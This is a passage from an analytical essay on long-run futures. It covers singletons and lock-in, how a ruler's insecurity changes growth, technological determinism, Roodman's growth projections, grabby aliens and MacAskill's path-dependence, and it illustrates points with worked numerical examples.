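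Hanson could accept the case for error correction and still expect decay, because in his account systems rot as people keep adapting them to new conditions, and exact copying doesn't make adaptation easier. The disagreement depends partly on how much the world would keep changing. If technology had reached its limits and the singleton had no rivals, the singleton might have little left to adapt to, and a fixed design could serve for a very long time. But if the singleton kept developing technology to make civilisation safer, it would keep creating new conditions to adapt to.

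Riedel's earlier definition of lock-in separates power from values. According to *What is lock-in?*, an AGI singleton locks in its values if they do not change over time, so supremacy alone is not enough. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, Holden Karnofsky called lock-in one of the weakest points of his case that this could be the most important century in history. He described his earlier treatment as hand-wavy and noted that it rested partly on informal notes by Riedel. The 2022 paper defends the idea in much more technical detail, but there is still no historical example to test it against.

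### Distance and outside rivals

Control becomes harder as a civilisation spreads out. The nearest star is a little over four light-years away, so a report from there and the reply would take more than eight years. A rebel group growing by 3 percent a year would become about 29 percent larger in that time. At a distance of 100 light-years, the group could grow about 400-fold in the 200 years before new orders arrived, and any ships sent to stop it would take longer to arrive than the orders.

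A singleton could try to keep control of its colonies by sending loyal guardians with each one. The guardians would not need to wait for orders, because they would all have the same goals and could predict one another's decisions. But more colonies would mean more chances for one to break away. If each of a million colonies had a one in a billion chance of breaking away in a given year, one would do so about every thousand years. The singleton could survive many such losses if it kept enough strength in neighbouring colonies to defeat each breakaway before it spread.

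Hanson expects a world government to ban interstellar colonies because staying at home avoids these rebellions. The ban would have to succeed every time, since a single group that escaped could found a civilisation beyond the government's reach. It would also leave the surrounding stars to anyone else who arrived. Hanson calls civilisations that keep expanding "grabby aliens", and a singleton confined to one solar system might one day meet one with vastly more resources. The singleton would then lose the supremacy it had held within its reach for millions of years, even if it had made no mistake at home. How much this danger matters depends on whether such aliens exist and how far away they are, which nobody knows.

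### How insecurity changes growth

The risk of losing power can change the growth path long before the ruler falls. Olson (1993), in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, compared "roving bandits", who steal what they can and move on, with a "stationary bandit", who settles down as dictator and collects taxes. People have little reason to produce anything that a roving bandit will take. A secure dictator expects to keep collecting taxes, so he benefits when his subjects produce more.

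A ruler who taxes the whole economy has a stake in its output, which McGuire and Olson (1996) called "encompassing" in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*. This stake gives him a reason to limit taxes and to pay for public goods such as roads and courts. Suppose output is 100 without taxes and falls by 1 for each percentage point of tax. The ruler raises the most revenue with a tax of 50 percent, which cuts output to 50 and brings in 25. At 90 percent, he would collect only 9. Because he receives half of any increase in output when the tax is 50 percent, he gains from spending an extra pound on roads only if it raises output by more than two pounds. A planner who valued everyone's income equally would build any road that raised output by more than it cost.

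McGuire and Olson also proved that a majority that earns income in the market takes less than an autocrat, and takes nothing for itself if its share of market income is large enough. In the same example, a ruling group that earns 30 percent of market income chooses a tax of about 29 percent, and one that earns half or more chooses zero. A singleton that owned much of the economy might behave the same way. The argument holds without outside rivals, but only if the ruler wants what the subjects produce. A machine that did not need human labour would have no such reason to leave people anything.

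A ruler who may lose power has less reason to wait for future taxes. *An Olsonian puzzle* summarises Olson's prediction that, other things being equal, secure autocrats tax less and invest more in public goods than those who fear being deposed. The planner's growth rule gives an estimate of the effect on investment. If the ruler cares nothing about what happens after a fall, a constant yearly chance of overthrow works like extra time preference. The results below assume a net return of 5 percent, a time preference of 2 percent and a curvature of 2.

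| Yearly chance of overthrow | Average time in power | Growth the ruler chooses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unlimited | 1.5% a year |
| 0.2% | 500 years | 1.4% a year |
| 3% | 33 years | 0 |
| 10% | 10 years | −3.5% a year |

A singleton that expected to last 500 years would invest almost as much as one that expected to last forever. It could therefore follow a long-term growth policy and still not last long enough for its preferences to determine long-run outcomes.

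Growth may make a ruler safer, although the danger is fixed in the table. In *Political Instability and Growth in Dictatorships*, Jody Overland, Kenneth Simons and Michael Spagat model a dictator whose chance of losing power depends on the state of the economy. If the country starts with little capital, the dictator plunders it and the economy shrinks. If it starts with plenty, the dictator invests. Because capital also protects the regime, the economy eventually grows faster than would be best for society.

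Suppose the yearly chance of overthrow is 10 percent divided by the capital stock, and the ruler assumes the current chance will never change. By the rule in the table, the ruler invests only if capital is above about 3.3. Below that level, the economy shrinks, which raises the chance of overthrow and gives the ruler even less reason to invest. Two rulers with the same preferences and technology could therefore have one growing economy and one shrinking economy because they started with different amounts of capital. A singleton would start with the whole world's capital, so its economy would probably grow, unless it had come to power through a very destructive war.

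Growth may also make a ruler less safe. In *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (2006), Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that new technology can weaken the advantages that keep a ruling elite in power, so the elite may block it even if it would make the country richer. They found that elites are unlikely to do this when they are very secure or face strong political competition. Elites are more likely to do it when they face little competition but still fear losing their position.

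The following invented figures show why. Staying in power is worth 100 to the ruler without a new technology and 120 with it.

| Ruler's position | Chance of keeping power if the ruler blocks | Chance if the ruler adopts | Better choice for the ruler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very secure | 99% | 98% | Adopt (117.6 against 99) |
| Threatened by the new technology | 80% | 50% | Block (80 against 60) |
| In strong competition | 30% | 40% | Adopt (48 against 30) |

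Blocking economic change is dangerous for a ruler whose rivals will replace him if he falls behind. Acemoglu and Robinson use their theory to explain why the rulers of Russia and Austria-Hungary resisted industrialisation in the nineteenth century. Foreign threats can weaken this resistance, and Russia began building railways much faster after it lost the Crimean War.

A singleton would never face that pressure from abroad. If it were also safe from its own subjects and officials, it would have no political reason to block technology and could follow its other preferences. But a world ruler that still feared a revolt would be in the middle row of the table, with no foreign competitor to make stagnation dangerous. Such a ruler might hold back growth everywhere for as long as the fear lasted, even if it would otherwise prefer a richer world.

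## What the models imply for technological determinism

Technological determinism is the view that technology, rather than human choice, fixes the main course of social change. A world ruler who could block a technology everywhere would be an exception. Determinists can reply that no such ruler has ever existed and that, without one, competition forces everyone to adopt useful technology. The models of selection support much of this reply, but only over long periods and while competition lasts.

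### Strong and weak forms

In the strong form of technological determinism, technology develops by its own internal logic and determines how society changes (Jedlička 2026, *Why do we need social singularity?*). In the weak form, society also influences technology, but technical momentum plays the larger role.

From the 1960s to the 1980s, several scholars wrote about technology as though it had a will of its own. Jacques Ellul thought people do choose, but under heavy pressure to choose whatever works best. Later sociologists and historians studied individual inventions and found dead ends and people with rival plans. For example, nothing had fixed the shape of the bicycle in advance. Scholars came to apply the label "technological determinism" mostly to their opponents.

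The political scientist Allan Dafoe defended the idea in his 2015 paper *On Technological Determinism*. He treated it as a family of claims and argued that its supporters and critics could both be right, at different scales. A historian who follows one invention for ten years sees choices everywhere, while someone who compares societies thousands of years apart sees transport getting faster, buildings getting taller and people using more energy.

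Dafoe described some of the views in this family in an interview with 80,000 Hours in February 2025. In "technological politics", people build their aims into things, as when planners gave Paris straight boulevards that helped cavalry reach riots. "Technological momentum" means that a system is hard to leave once it is built. For example, after Americans spread their cities out for cars, they found it hard to create dense centres for pedestrians. Both claims leave room for choice at the start.

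Dafoe's main mechanism leaves less room for choice. A group can ignore a new technology, but if another group gains an advantage from it, the first must eventually adopt it or lose its resources to the second. Opponents of determinism often say that technology merely opens a door, and Dafoe replied that "it's military economic competition that forces us through". The historian Alex Roland uses the same image to argue against determinism, because people decide both to open the door and to walk through it. He and Dafoe disagree about how free people are when they decide to walk through.

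Milner and Solstad's *Technological Change and the International System* gives a reason to think that a state's choice to adopt technology is often not very free. States rely overwhelmingly on technology from abroad, and leaders have more reason to speed up its adoption when they fear attack or coercion. If this is right, technology should spread more slowly in a world that one power dominates.

### How much preferences matter over time

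Suppose a technology raises a society's growth from 2 to 3 percent a year. Some societies adopt it, while others refuse because they dislike what it does to their way of life. Each society passes its attitude on. The table compares a world where almost everyone refuses at first with one where opinion is evenly divided.

| Years | Adopters' share of world wealth if they start with 1% | Adopters' share if they start with 50% |
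|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.7% | 73% |
| 500 | 60% | 99.3% |
| 1,500 | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% |

The two worlds differ greatly after a century because people in them wanted different things, but after 1,500 years they are indistinguishable. As Dafoe argued, a constructivist who studied the first hundred years and a determinist who studied the whole period could both be right.

Time has the opposite effect when one agent keeps control. Two of the planners described earlier have the same technology but discount later well-being at 2 and 8 percent a year. After 100 years, people under the patient planner consume about 11 times as much as people under the impatient one, and after 500 years, about 1.8 million times as much. If the return on capital falls as capital accumulates, the gap eventually stops widening, but it does not close.

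Nobody has proved a theorem that connects these two kinds of model. Together, they suggest that technology and selection determine much of the long-run outcome, whatever people prefer, when competition is strong and lineages inherit their differences. They also suggest that an agent with lasting control can choose the outcome it prefers from those that technology makes feasible.

Technological determinism may still apply before a singleton forms, because competition can affect which agent gains control. Suppose that each society's chance of founding the singleton equals its share of world wealth at the time. If adopters start with 1 percent of world wealth, the chance that one of them founds the singleton is 2.7 percent if it forms after 100 years and 60 percent if it forms after 500. After 1,500 years, the founder is almost certain to be an adopter. Competition would therefore already have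 selected the preferences that a late singleton is free to follow.

Technology can also determine the winner more directly, by giving one country a weapon or a growth rate that others cannot match in time. Or the winner may be lucky, for example because a rival's experiment failed. In that case technology does not determine the outcome, but most people have not chosen it either.

### What people will eventually be able to do

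Bostrom made a narrower claim, the technological completion conjecture, in *The Future of Humanity*. It holds that if scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. Choices about research can still affect the order in which people obtain these capabilities and when, and the conjecture leaves open what people will do with them.

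Under the proviso, the conjecture does not apply if extinction or a singleton ends research. It would be false, however, if a singleton kept funding research but blocked one important capability forever. Bostrom recognised this possibility, and also that some capability might prove too difficult even for an endless effort.

The conjecture is most plausible when many groups do research independently. Suppose ten countries each have a 1 percent chance per year of making a certain invention. The chance that none of them has made it after a century is about 1 in 23,000. If nine of the countries give up the research, this chance rises to 37 percent, but it falls to 1 in 23,000 after a thousand years. Refusal by most of the world therefore delays the invention, but someone almost certainly still makes it eventually.

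Simultaneous inventions are often cited as evidence that technologies are inevitable. Kelly (2010) cites a report that at least six men claimed to have applied electricity to the railway independently. He suggests that if we could replay history, very similar inventions would appear in a similar order. But those six men already had railways and electric motors, so their claims show that one step was likely given the technology they had. They are weaker evidence about a history that started differently. *Are technologies inevitable* frames the question as one of path dependence, which is strong if the starting point greatly affects the end point. Bostrom's conjecture requires path dependence to be weak only in the very long run, and only for basic capabilities.

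### Futures that nobody chose

The world can reach an unwanted outcome even if the order of invention is not fixed. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* defines an "evolutionary future" as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. The world must differ greatly and persistently from what the dominant actors would have picked before the competition began. A compromise that leaves everyone slightly dissatisfied does not count, and neither does competition that someone set up on purpose, as when a government lets firms compete for customers. An evolutionary future could still turn out well.

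Assadi's main historical example is the rise of agriculture. Farming produces more food from a given area than hunting and gathering, so farmers had larger populations and tended to win fights over land. If an area could feed ten farmers for every forager, the farmers would have the advantage even if one forager could fight off two or three of them. Over thousands of years, foragers moved away, died or took up farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease than foragers. The writer Jared Diamond called the change the worst mistake in human history, but Assadi objects that it was not really a mistake, because nobody chose it.

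Individual families presumably chose to plant crops, and some may have eaten better that year. But nobody chose a world of farmers, since no one in the Stone Age could have coordinated all of humanity. The example therefore holds even if, as constructivists point out, people make decisions at every step. The historical explanation is less certain, and Assadi claims only that competition between communities is a plausible one.

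Competition might produce an evolutionary future by keeping one set of practices dominant indefinitely, once technology has stopped changing what works. It might also change what agents want. If people later found a way to stop competing, they would then choose a different future than their ancestors would have, which is the problem of the late singleton.

Modern life may make competition look weaker than it is. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer, and this probably costs them money without endangering them. Assadi gives two reasons why the freedom to make such choices may be temporary. Population may eventually catch up with output, as Malthus expected. Technology also changes too quickly for selection to make the fastest-growing practices dominant. With a growth advantage of one percentage point, a practice that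 starts with 1 percent of the world's wealth reaches only about 1.6 percent in 50 years. If a new technology then favours something else, the practice never takes over.

### Three ways to prevent one

Assadi argues that an evolutionary future is hard to avoid without a world government, strong multilateral coordination or a strong defensive advantage. Each makes it possible to choose a different future but doesn't guarantee it, since even a world government might not restrain competition.

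A world government could ban practices that give their users an advantage but that almost everyone would rather do without. It might form gradually, as national elites merge into a global one. Assadi cites the similar rules on human cloning in very different countries as a sign of this convergence. It might also form by conquest, which technology can aid in ways other than economic growth. North Korea has about a twentieth of South Korea's output but far more than a twentieth of its influence, because it has nuclear weapons and can shell Seoul. If only one nuclear power learned to block nuclear missiles, it might conquer the world without first outgrowing other countries economically.

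People can coordinate without a ruler. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey limited the number of licences and divided the sea into numbered fishing spots. They drew lots for the spots and moved along by one each day, so everyone got a turn at the best ones. The fishers monitored the system themselves. Elinor Ostrom used such arrangements to show that shared resources need neither state management nor private owners.

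States find this harder, partly because they hide information and cannot bind themselves to keep agreements. Suppose that two countries dispute territory worth 100, agree that the first has a 60 percent chance of winning a war, and would each lose 10 by fighting. War is then worth 50 to the first country and 30 to the second, so both do better if the first peacefully takes anything between 50 and 70. But they may still fight if one secretly believes its chances are better and so asks for too much. The second may also prefer to fight now if the new territory would raise the first country's chances in a later war.

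Assadi considers technologies that might help. Reliable lie detectors could show how determined a leader is, and some forms of cryptography might let a state prove one fact about its weapons without revealing others. States could deposit money that they would forfeit if they broke a treaty, or jointly build robots to enforce it. But inspectors would have to trust the machines. In a 2015 programming contest about an imaginary disarmament inspection, entrants wrote code that looked honest but was designed to deceive. The winning program could make an object with very little nuclear material pass as a warhead, so a country could get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept.

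Some writers expect advanced AI systems to cooperate easily because they could read one another's code. Assadi doubts that this argument is strong enough to rely on. If these systems resemble today's neural networks, their code may be no easier for them to read or change than our brains are for us.

Cooperation would also be easier if people came to want the same things. Richer people may have less reason to fight over an extra dollar, and better social science might settle some political disagreements. If there are moral facts that careful inquiry can discover, values may converge too. But competition could just as well produce agents whose desire for resources never weakens.

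A secure treaty among all the major powers could amount to a singleton, but many agreements are much narrower, like the one among Alanya's fishers, which covered only fishing. A world with many such agreements would have no supreme agency, but competition might shift to whatever the agreements left out.

A strong defensive advantage is more clearly an alternative to a singleton, because the societies it protects would not need to agree about anything. Some hunter-gatherers on the Andaman Islands kept their way of life for thousands of years because farmers could not reach them by sea. The expansion of space will eventually separate groups of galaxies so far that none can affect another. Societies that competed hard until then could afterwards live as they liked, which parallels the argument that patient altruists can postpone their spending.

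If growth rates keep differing, a fixed defensive advantage only delays the point at which one society can conquer another. For example, if two societies start equal and one keeps growing a percentage point faster, it will eventually have enough resources to overcome the other's defence.

| Resources an attacker needs, relative to the defender | Years until the slower society is vulnerable |
|---|---|
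| 10 times as much | 230 |
| 1,000 times as much | 690 |
| 1 million times as much | 1,380 |

The slower society is permanently safe only if its rival stops pulling ahead or if, as with separated galaxies, no amount of resources could overcome its defences. The gap could eventually close as both societies grow towards physical limits. Until then, a society that relied on defence would have to match its rivals' growth fairly closely, so it could not fully ignore them.

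Assadi uses the three conditions to set a lower bound on the probability of an evolutionary future, but is cautious about trying to prevent one. A movement for world government might produce the global tyranny that Caplan feared. And if competition shapes history as strongly as the worry about an evolutionary future implies, deliberate efforts to change history's course are less likely to succeed.

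### Technologies that societies have refused

The best-known apparent exception to Dafoe's mechanism is the gun in Japan. Portuguese traders brought firearms there in 1543, and Japanese armies soon used them in large numbers. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin argued that Japan then went back to the sword for more than two centuries under the Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers who ended its civil wars.

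Later research has weakened the claim that Japan gave up firearms. The historian David Howell found that guns remained common in the countryside, where farmers fired them to scare animals away from crops. Lords also kept guns in their arsenals. The authorities regulated who could have guns and how they could use them, and Japan did little to improve the weapons.

This more modest version fits the models well. Japan's shogun resembled a hegemon behind a strong natural defence. After 1615, the shogun had no serious military rival at home and faced little threat from abroad, so nobody had to keep up with better weapons. That protection ended when American warships arrived in 1853, and Japanese lords soon began to buy modern arms. The example suggests that concentrated power can slow a technology for centuries, and that outsiders can quickly end the delay.

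More recent refusals did not need a hegemon. Governments agreed to phase out CFCs, chemicals once common in refrigerators and spray cans, because they damage the ozone layer. Industry had substitutes for most uses, so a country that kept the agreement lost little. Countries have also restricted human cloning, but a government that ignored the restrictions would wait about twenty years for its first adult clones and might gain nothing from them. A country probably gives up more by restricting nuclear power, although it can burn gas or coal instead.

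A clear exception to Dafoe's mechanism would have to be a case in which people refused, for many centuries, a technology that gave their rivals a large advantage. None of these cases meets that description. They do not confirm the mechanism either, because a determinist can always say that a refusal has not lasted long enough, or that the technology was not useful enough to matter. To make the claim testable, its supporters would need to say beforehand how large an advantage should overcome resistance, and how soon.

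### The dispute over AI

The argument has recently returned in discussions of AI. Mechanize, a company that aims at "the full automation of the economy", published an essay in 2025 called *The future of AI is already written*. It compares humanity to a stream flowing into a valley, and argues that efforts to steer can delay the arrival but not prevent it. On this view, a company that built tools to assist workers would not save their jobs, because someone else would build agents to replace them.

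In *Technocalvinism*, Drago rejects total determinism and argues that people can still influence which technologies come first. The order may matter a great deal even if every technology eventually arrives. Suppose a dangerous invention brings a 1 percent chance of catastrophe each year until someone develops a protection against it. The total risk is about 10 percent if the protection comes ten years after the invention, and 26 percent if it comes thirty years after. Delaying a technology can also change who is in control when it arrives.

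Accepting determinism does not settle whether the result will be good. *Water Above the Ocean*, written by someone more determinist than most, points out that Mechanize argues at length that technology determines social outcomes but gives only a paragraph and a half to the claim that a highly automated world will be very good. The rise of agriculture is a reason to keep the two claims separate.

*Human agency at stake* replies to a critic of Mechanize who argued that a few people's actions have enormous effects and that technology could develop in several directions. The reply accepts that automation is inevitable but denies that this inevitability is what limits human agency. It also objects that the critic's view comes close to attributing history to the will of powerful individuals. That objection also applies to singletons. If one agent's preferences decide the future, technological determinism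 is false, but nearly everyone else has as little influence as they would if it were true.

In his 80,000 Hours interview, Dafoe addressed a related criticism that treating artificial general intelligence as inevitable discourages citizens from imagining alternatives. He answered that people who want to shape history need an accurate picture of what is possible, so that they do not waste effort that the rest of the system will fully offset. But he also said that a great deal depends on a few individuals at pivotal moments, and gave this as a reason for moving to Google DeepMind, where he could advise people who make important decisions about AI.

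Belief in inevitability may itself affect what happens. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) trace belief in AI's inevitability partly to the writer Vernor Vinge, who in 1993 added the human desire for competitive advantage to his reasons for expecting superhuman machines. They argue that people who are sure AI will transform society have a strong incentive to develop it first, which adds to the competition. As an example of such confidence failing badly, they cite the historian Henry Adams, who in the 1900s extrapolated from the growth of coal extraction and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

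Whether belief can make a race inevitable depends on what each competitor stands to gain. Suppose that two laboratories must each decide whether to race or hold back, with these invented payoffs for either one:

| | The other holds back | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

A laboratory does better to hold back if it thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. An essay that convinced both laboratories that the race was unstoppable would make them race, although both would prefer that neither did. Jedlička compares this kind of effect to the failure of a bank whose customers expect it to fail. He also criticises scenarios in which society moves towards disaster without serious opposition, because fear of AI could lead people to organise against it.

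If the payoff for racing alone were 5 instead of 3, each laboratory would do better to race whatever it expected the other to do, so a more hopeful essay would not change their choices. Protest that restrained only one laboratory would not be enough either. Someone would have to change the payoffs for both, by enforcing a treaty or gaining authority over the two laboratories.

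## How the models change forecasts of the long run

Under continued competition, technology and selection determine much of the long-run outcome. A lasting singleton could choose among the outcomes that technology allows. Nobody knows which kind of world is coming, so a forecaster has to allow for both. If p is the chance that a lasting singleton forms, then

P(outcome) = p × P(outcome under a lasting singleton) + (1 − p) × P(outcome under continued competition)

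This is the ordinary rule for averaging over two cases, and it does not depend on any of the models. As an illustration, suppose that civilisation survives and that p, the probability of a singleton, is 0.4. Suppose also that the chance of a cap on growth is 0.5 under a singleton and 0.1 under continued competition. The overall chance of a cap is then 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.26. If p is 0.6 instead, the overall chance is 0.34.

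The effect of p on a forecast depends on how much the outcome's probability differs between the two worlds. In this example, a singleton makes a cap 40 percentage points more likely, so raising p by 10 points raises the forecast by 4 points. For an outcome equally likely in both worlds, p makes no difference. A singleton that rules for a few centuries and then falls belongs in the second term, because competition resumes.

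Averaging a quantity across scenarios can be misleading. If a singleton would hold the population at 10 billion and competition would raise it to 10 trillion, a 0.4 probability of a singleton gives an average of about 6 trillion, which is wrong in both scenarios. A forecast is more useful if it reports both figures and the probability of each.

### Where the numbers come from

Forecasters have the most evidence about how a competitive world would develop, because they can draw on thousands of years of growth, models of selection and war, and known physical limits. They have less evidence for p, the probability that a singleton forms, because history contains many hegemons but no singleton. If singletons formed at a constant rate of more than 1 in 4,000 per year, there would be less than a 5 percent chance of seeing none in the past 12,000 years. A rate of exactly 1 in 4,000 gives a 22 percent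 chance that one forms in the next thousand years, so the record is compatible with a chance of anywhere from zero to about 22 percent over that period. Even this range is unreliable, because it assumes a constant rate, and a future ruler might be able to govern the whole planet, which no ancient ruler could. Estimates of p therefore depend mostly on judgement.

There is even less evidence about what a singleton would do. Economists can use growth theory to work out what follows from a planner's preferences, but not to predict which preferences the winner will have. If a forecaster puts the probability of a singleton, p, between 0.2 and 0.8, the chance of a cap under a singleton between 0.1 and 0.9, and the chance of a cap under competition between 0.02 and 0.3, the total chance of a cap could be anywhere from about 4 to 78 percent.

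The two worlds also call for different research. Forecasters of a competitive world need to know which technologies give an advantage, how reliably lineages pass on their traits, and whether attackers or defenders have the upper hand. For a singleton, they need to know who is likely to win, what the winner wants and how secure the winner will be. Averages are much less useful for forecasting a singleton. If a thousand independent societies each have an even chance of capping their own growth, between 45 and 55 percent of them will almost certainly do so, although selection will then favour the rest. A single ruler with the same even chance will cap growth either everywhere or nowhere.

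### Projecting past growth

A common way to forecast growth is to fit an equation to the past and extend it. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, did this with world output since 10,000 BCE. He put output in that year at $1.6 billion, which is 4 million people at a subsistence income of $400 each, and output in 2019 at $73.6 trillion, both in 1990 dollars. His technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), uses the equation

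dY = (sY^(1+B) + δY)dt + σ√(Y × Y^(1+B)) dW

Y is yearly world output. The term with s is growth from reinvested output, and B describes returns to scale, as b did in the earlier equation for a single agent. The term with δ, which is negative, represents wear and loss. The last term adds a random shock, dW, at every moment, scaled by σ.

Without the shocks, an economy with positive B either explodes or dies out, unless it starts exactly at the threshold between the two. If s is 0.02, B is 1 and δ is −0.01, that threshold is 0.5. An economy of size 0.6 grows by 0.2 percent a year at first, and then faster. One of size 0.4 shrinks by 0.2 percent a year at first and keeps shrinking. The shocks can push an economy across the threshold in either direction.

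Roodman estimated B at 0.55. If losses are negligible, the growth rate rises by about 46 percent each time output doubles. Starting from output in 2019, half of the model's possible futures reach infinite output by 2047, and the chance that output never becomes infinite is about 1 in 10⁶⁹. The early figures are very uncertain, but when Roodman raised or lowered them substantially, the median year stayed between 2043 and 2050.

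Roodman did not expect infinite output, which is physically impossible, but he thought it would be a mistake to dismiss the result. Standard growth models predict steady growth largely because economists assume technology improves at a constant rate. If output also pays for better technology, growth tends to accelerate. In his example, an economy starts with one unit of each input and one unit of output. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology as well makes it four times as large. Four times the output pays for four times the investment, so each input rises from 2 units to 6, and output rises ninefold to 36.

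*Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto, 2025) points out that the infinity depends on treating growth as perfectly continuous. In the earlier example with a = 0.02 and b = 1, an agent that starts at size 1 becomes infinite after 50 years. If it grows in yearly steps instead, its size after 50 years is only about 18. Its growth is still explosive, however, and its size passes a million seven years later.

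Actual world output mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the histories Roodman simulated from 10,000 BCE. The model does worse when he fits it only to the data before a given date and uses it to predict the next figure. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of these predictions, and growth since 1990 has been slower than predicted. In an earlier forecast of this kind, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues projected in 1960, apparently as a joke, that world population would become infinite on 13 November 2026. But the population growth rate peaked in 1968 and had halved by 2020.

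Roodman took his result as a sign that the human economy is unstable, and thought it might collapse as well as explode. When he added natural resources that production uses up, the simulated explosion turned into a crash.

### Why past growth cannot predict a decision to stop

Suppose two planets have identical histories up to 2019. Competition continues on one, while on the other a singleton forms in 2040 and holds output constant from then on. An equation fitted to the data up to 2019 gives the same forecast for both, however well it fits.

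The random shocks cannot represent the singleton's decision. They model events such as plagues and lucky inventions, and are as likely to raise output as to lower it. To hold output constant, they would have to cancel growth exactly for as long as the halt lasted. Roodman acknowledges that his model leaves out how people change their behaviour when circumstances change. Its rates of investment and loss stay fixed, and it does not include people planning for the future.

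The figure of 1 in 10⁶⁹ is therefore conditional on the equation holding. In the illustration with p = 0.4, a singleton caps growth in a fifth of all futures. If it does so before the explosion, the chance that output never explodes is at least 20 percent, even if an explosion is certain under competition. A forecaster could add a yearly chance that growth stops for good, but could not estimate it from the data, which contain no such event.

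### When some civilisations stop and others expand

A singleton that stops growth on one planet does not stop it elsewhere. In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) model "grabby" civilisations, which expand at a common speed, visibly change the space they occupy, and prevent civilisations like ours from arising there. Each expands until it meets another. A quiet civilisation is one that does not spread quickly, does not last, or leaves no visible mark.

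If some civilisations stop and others expand, the expanders fill the space. Suppose that 999 civilisations in a thousand stay at their own star, and that one spreads to a million galaxies with 100 billion stars each. All but about one in 100 trillion of the occupied stars then belong to the expander. If Earth is typical, its chance of producing an expander is only one in a thousand, but a forecaster can be almost certain that expanders will hold most occupied space.

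Hanson and colleagues use the model to explain why humanity seems to have appeared early in the history of the universe. They assume that advanced life requires several very unlikely steps, perhaps six. The chance of completing n such steps on a planet is proportional to the time available raised to the power n. With six steps, a planet habitable for ten times as long has a million times the chance. Many stars will last far longer than the sun, so most advanced life should appear much later than we did. But if grabby civilisations expand to fill the universe, civilisations like ours can arise only before then, which would explain why we appeared early.

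The model has only three parameters: how often grabby civilisations appear, how fast they expand, and the power n. Hanson and colleagues estimate the first by assuming that our current date is a typical time for a grabby civilisation to begin. They infer a high expansion speed from the absence of visible aliens, because light from a fast-expanding civilisation arrives only shortly before the civilisation does. By these estimates, grabby civilisations already control 40 to 50 percent of the universe, and we might meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years.

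The estimates also limit how common quiet civilisations can be. If many of them existed and each had a fair chance of becoming grabby, grabby civilisations would already fill the universe. If quiet civilisations last a million years on average, the chance that one turns grabby must be below about 1 in 10,000 for us to expect that even one other has ever existed in our galaxy, and below about 1 in 10 million for us to expect that one is active now. The calculation does not distinguish civilisations that died out from those that chose to stop, so a low chance of expansion is not evidence that singletons usually halt growth.

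Other explanations might remove the puzzle. For example, planets around long-lived stars may be unsuitable for life, in which case we did not appear so early. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machines could spread without changing much that astronomers can see, so an apparently empty sky is weaker evidence that nobody is expanding.

Vallstrom (2026), in *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, suggests that civilisations may have no reason to fill a galaxy because extra resources bring them so little benefit. If the benefit rises with the logarithm of resources, every doubling adds the same amount, so going from one galaxy to two is worth no more than going from one star to two, although it takes about 100 billion times as many stars. This gives a typical civilisation a good reason to stop expanding.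 But it would keep space empty only if nearly all civilisations, and every faction able to leave them, acted on it, because one exception could fill the space that the others left empty.

### How much this century could settle

Many people who think about the far future expect the effects of present actions, other than those that prevent extinction, to "wash out" over time. The models of selection support this view as long as competition continues. In the earlier example of a useful technology, a world where almost everyone refused it at first ended up the same as one where half adopted it. The philosopher William MacAskill argues against the view in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He looks for events that might easily not have happened, that would have effects lasting a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and that would predictably change how good the future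 is.

Some of his candidates would give people more control over the future, such as the AGI institutions described earlier, rulers who live forever, and the power for people to design their successors' values or make their own permanent. Others would remove things that have upset past attempts at such control, such as rival states and shocks from new inventions.

MacAskill also considers a world where defence is so much easier than attack that nobody can conquer anyone. If star systems are easy to defend, whoever claims them first might keep them for good. A forecaster could give this case its own term in the formula, because there is no singleton and yet competition no longer changes who owns what. Suppose the chance of a lasting singleton is 0.4, of such a stalemate 0.2 and of continued competition 0.4, and the chances of a cap in these cases are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 respectively. The total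 chance of a cap is then 0.30.

A government could achieve permanent security in stages. MacAskill imagines one that is very likely to last 10 years and uses that time to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The government has a chance of lasting for ever only if its risk of failure falls fast enough from one stage to the next. If the risk is 10 percent in the first stage and halves at every stage after that, the government has an 81 percent chance of lasting for ever.

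MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly because of events other than human extinction or AI taking control from people. Variance here measures how uncertain we are about how good the future will be. If the future could only be good or bad, news that moved the chance of a good future from 50 percent to either 79 or 21 percent would reduce the variance by a third. The figure is MacAskill's judgement and does not come from a model. It relies on his view that AGI will probably arrive this century and that very rapid technological progress will probably follow. He says he is not confident that the events he describes will occur.

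Almost no arrangement in history has lasted, which is a reason to doubt that a future one would. MacAskill replies by comparing history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably but always settles. The comparison shows that a long period of instability can end, but not that history's will, because friction stops the wheel and history might have no equivalent. His argument depends on whether the new technologies would make an arrangement last, and nobody has tried them yet.

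A reader of his LessWrong post, *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, objected that messages would travel too slowly for any culture to stay dominant across many star systems. This delay also weakens a singleton's hold on its colonies, but it matters less for who owns which stars. If each group can defend its own stars, the first division of territory may last even while the owners' cultures drift apart.

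Human extinction may also mainly change who settles our part of the universe, rather than whether anyone does. MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that, if humans died out but most other mammals survived, another species would eventually build a civilisation. If all life on Earth ended, he puts the chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe at around 50 percent. If both chances are exactly half, and the second also applies when no other species on Earth replaces us, another civilisation takes our place in three cases out of four.

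### Objections to forecasts over thousands of years

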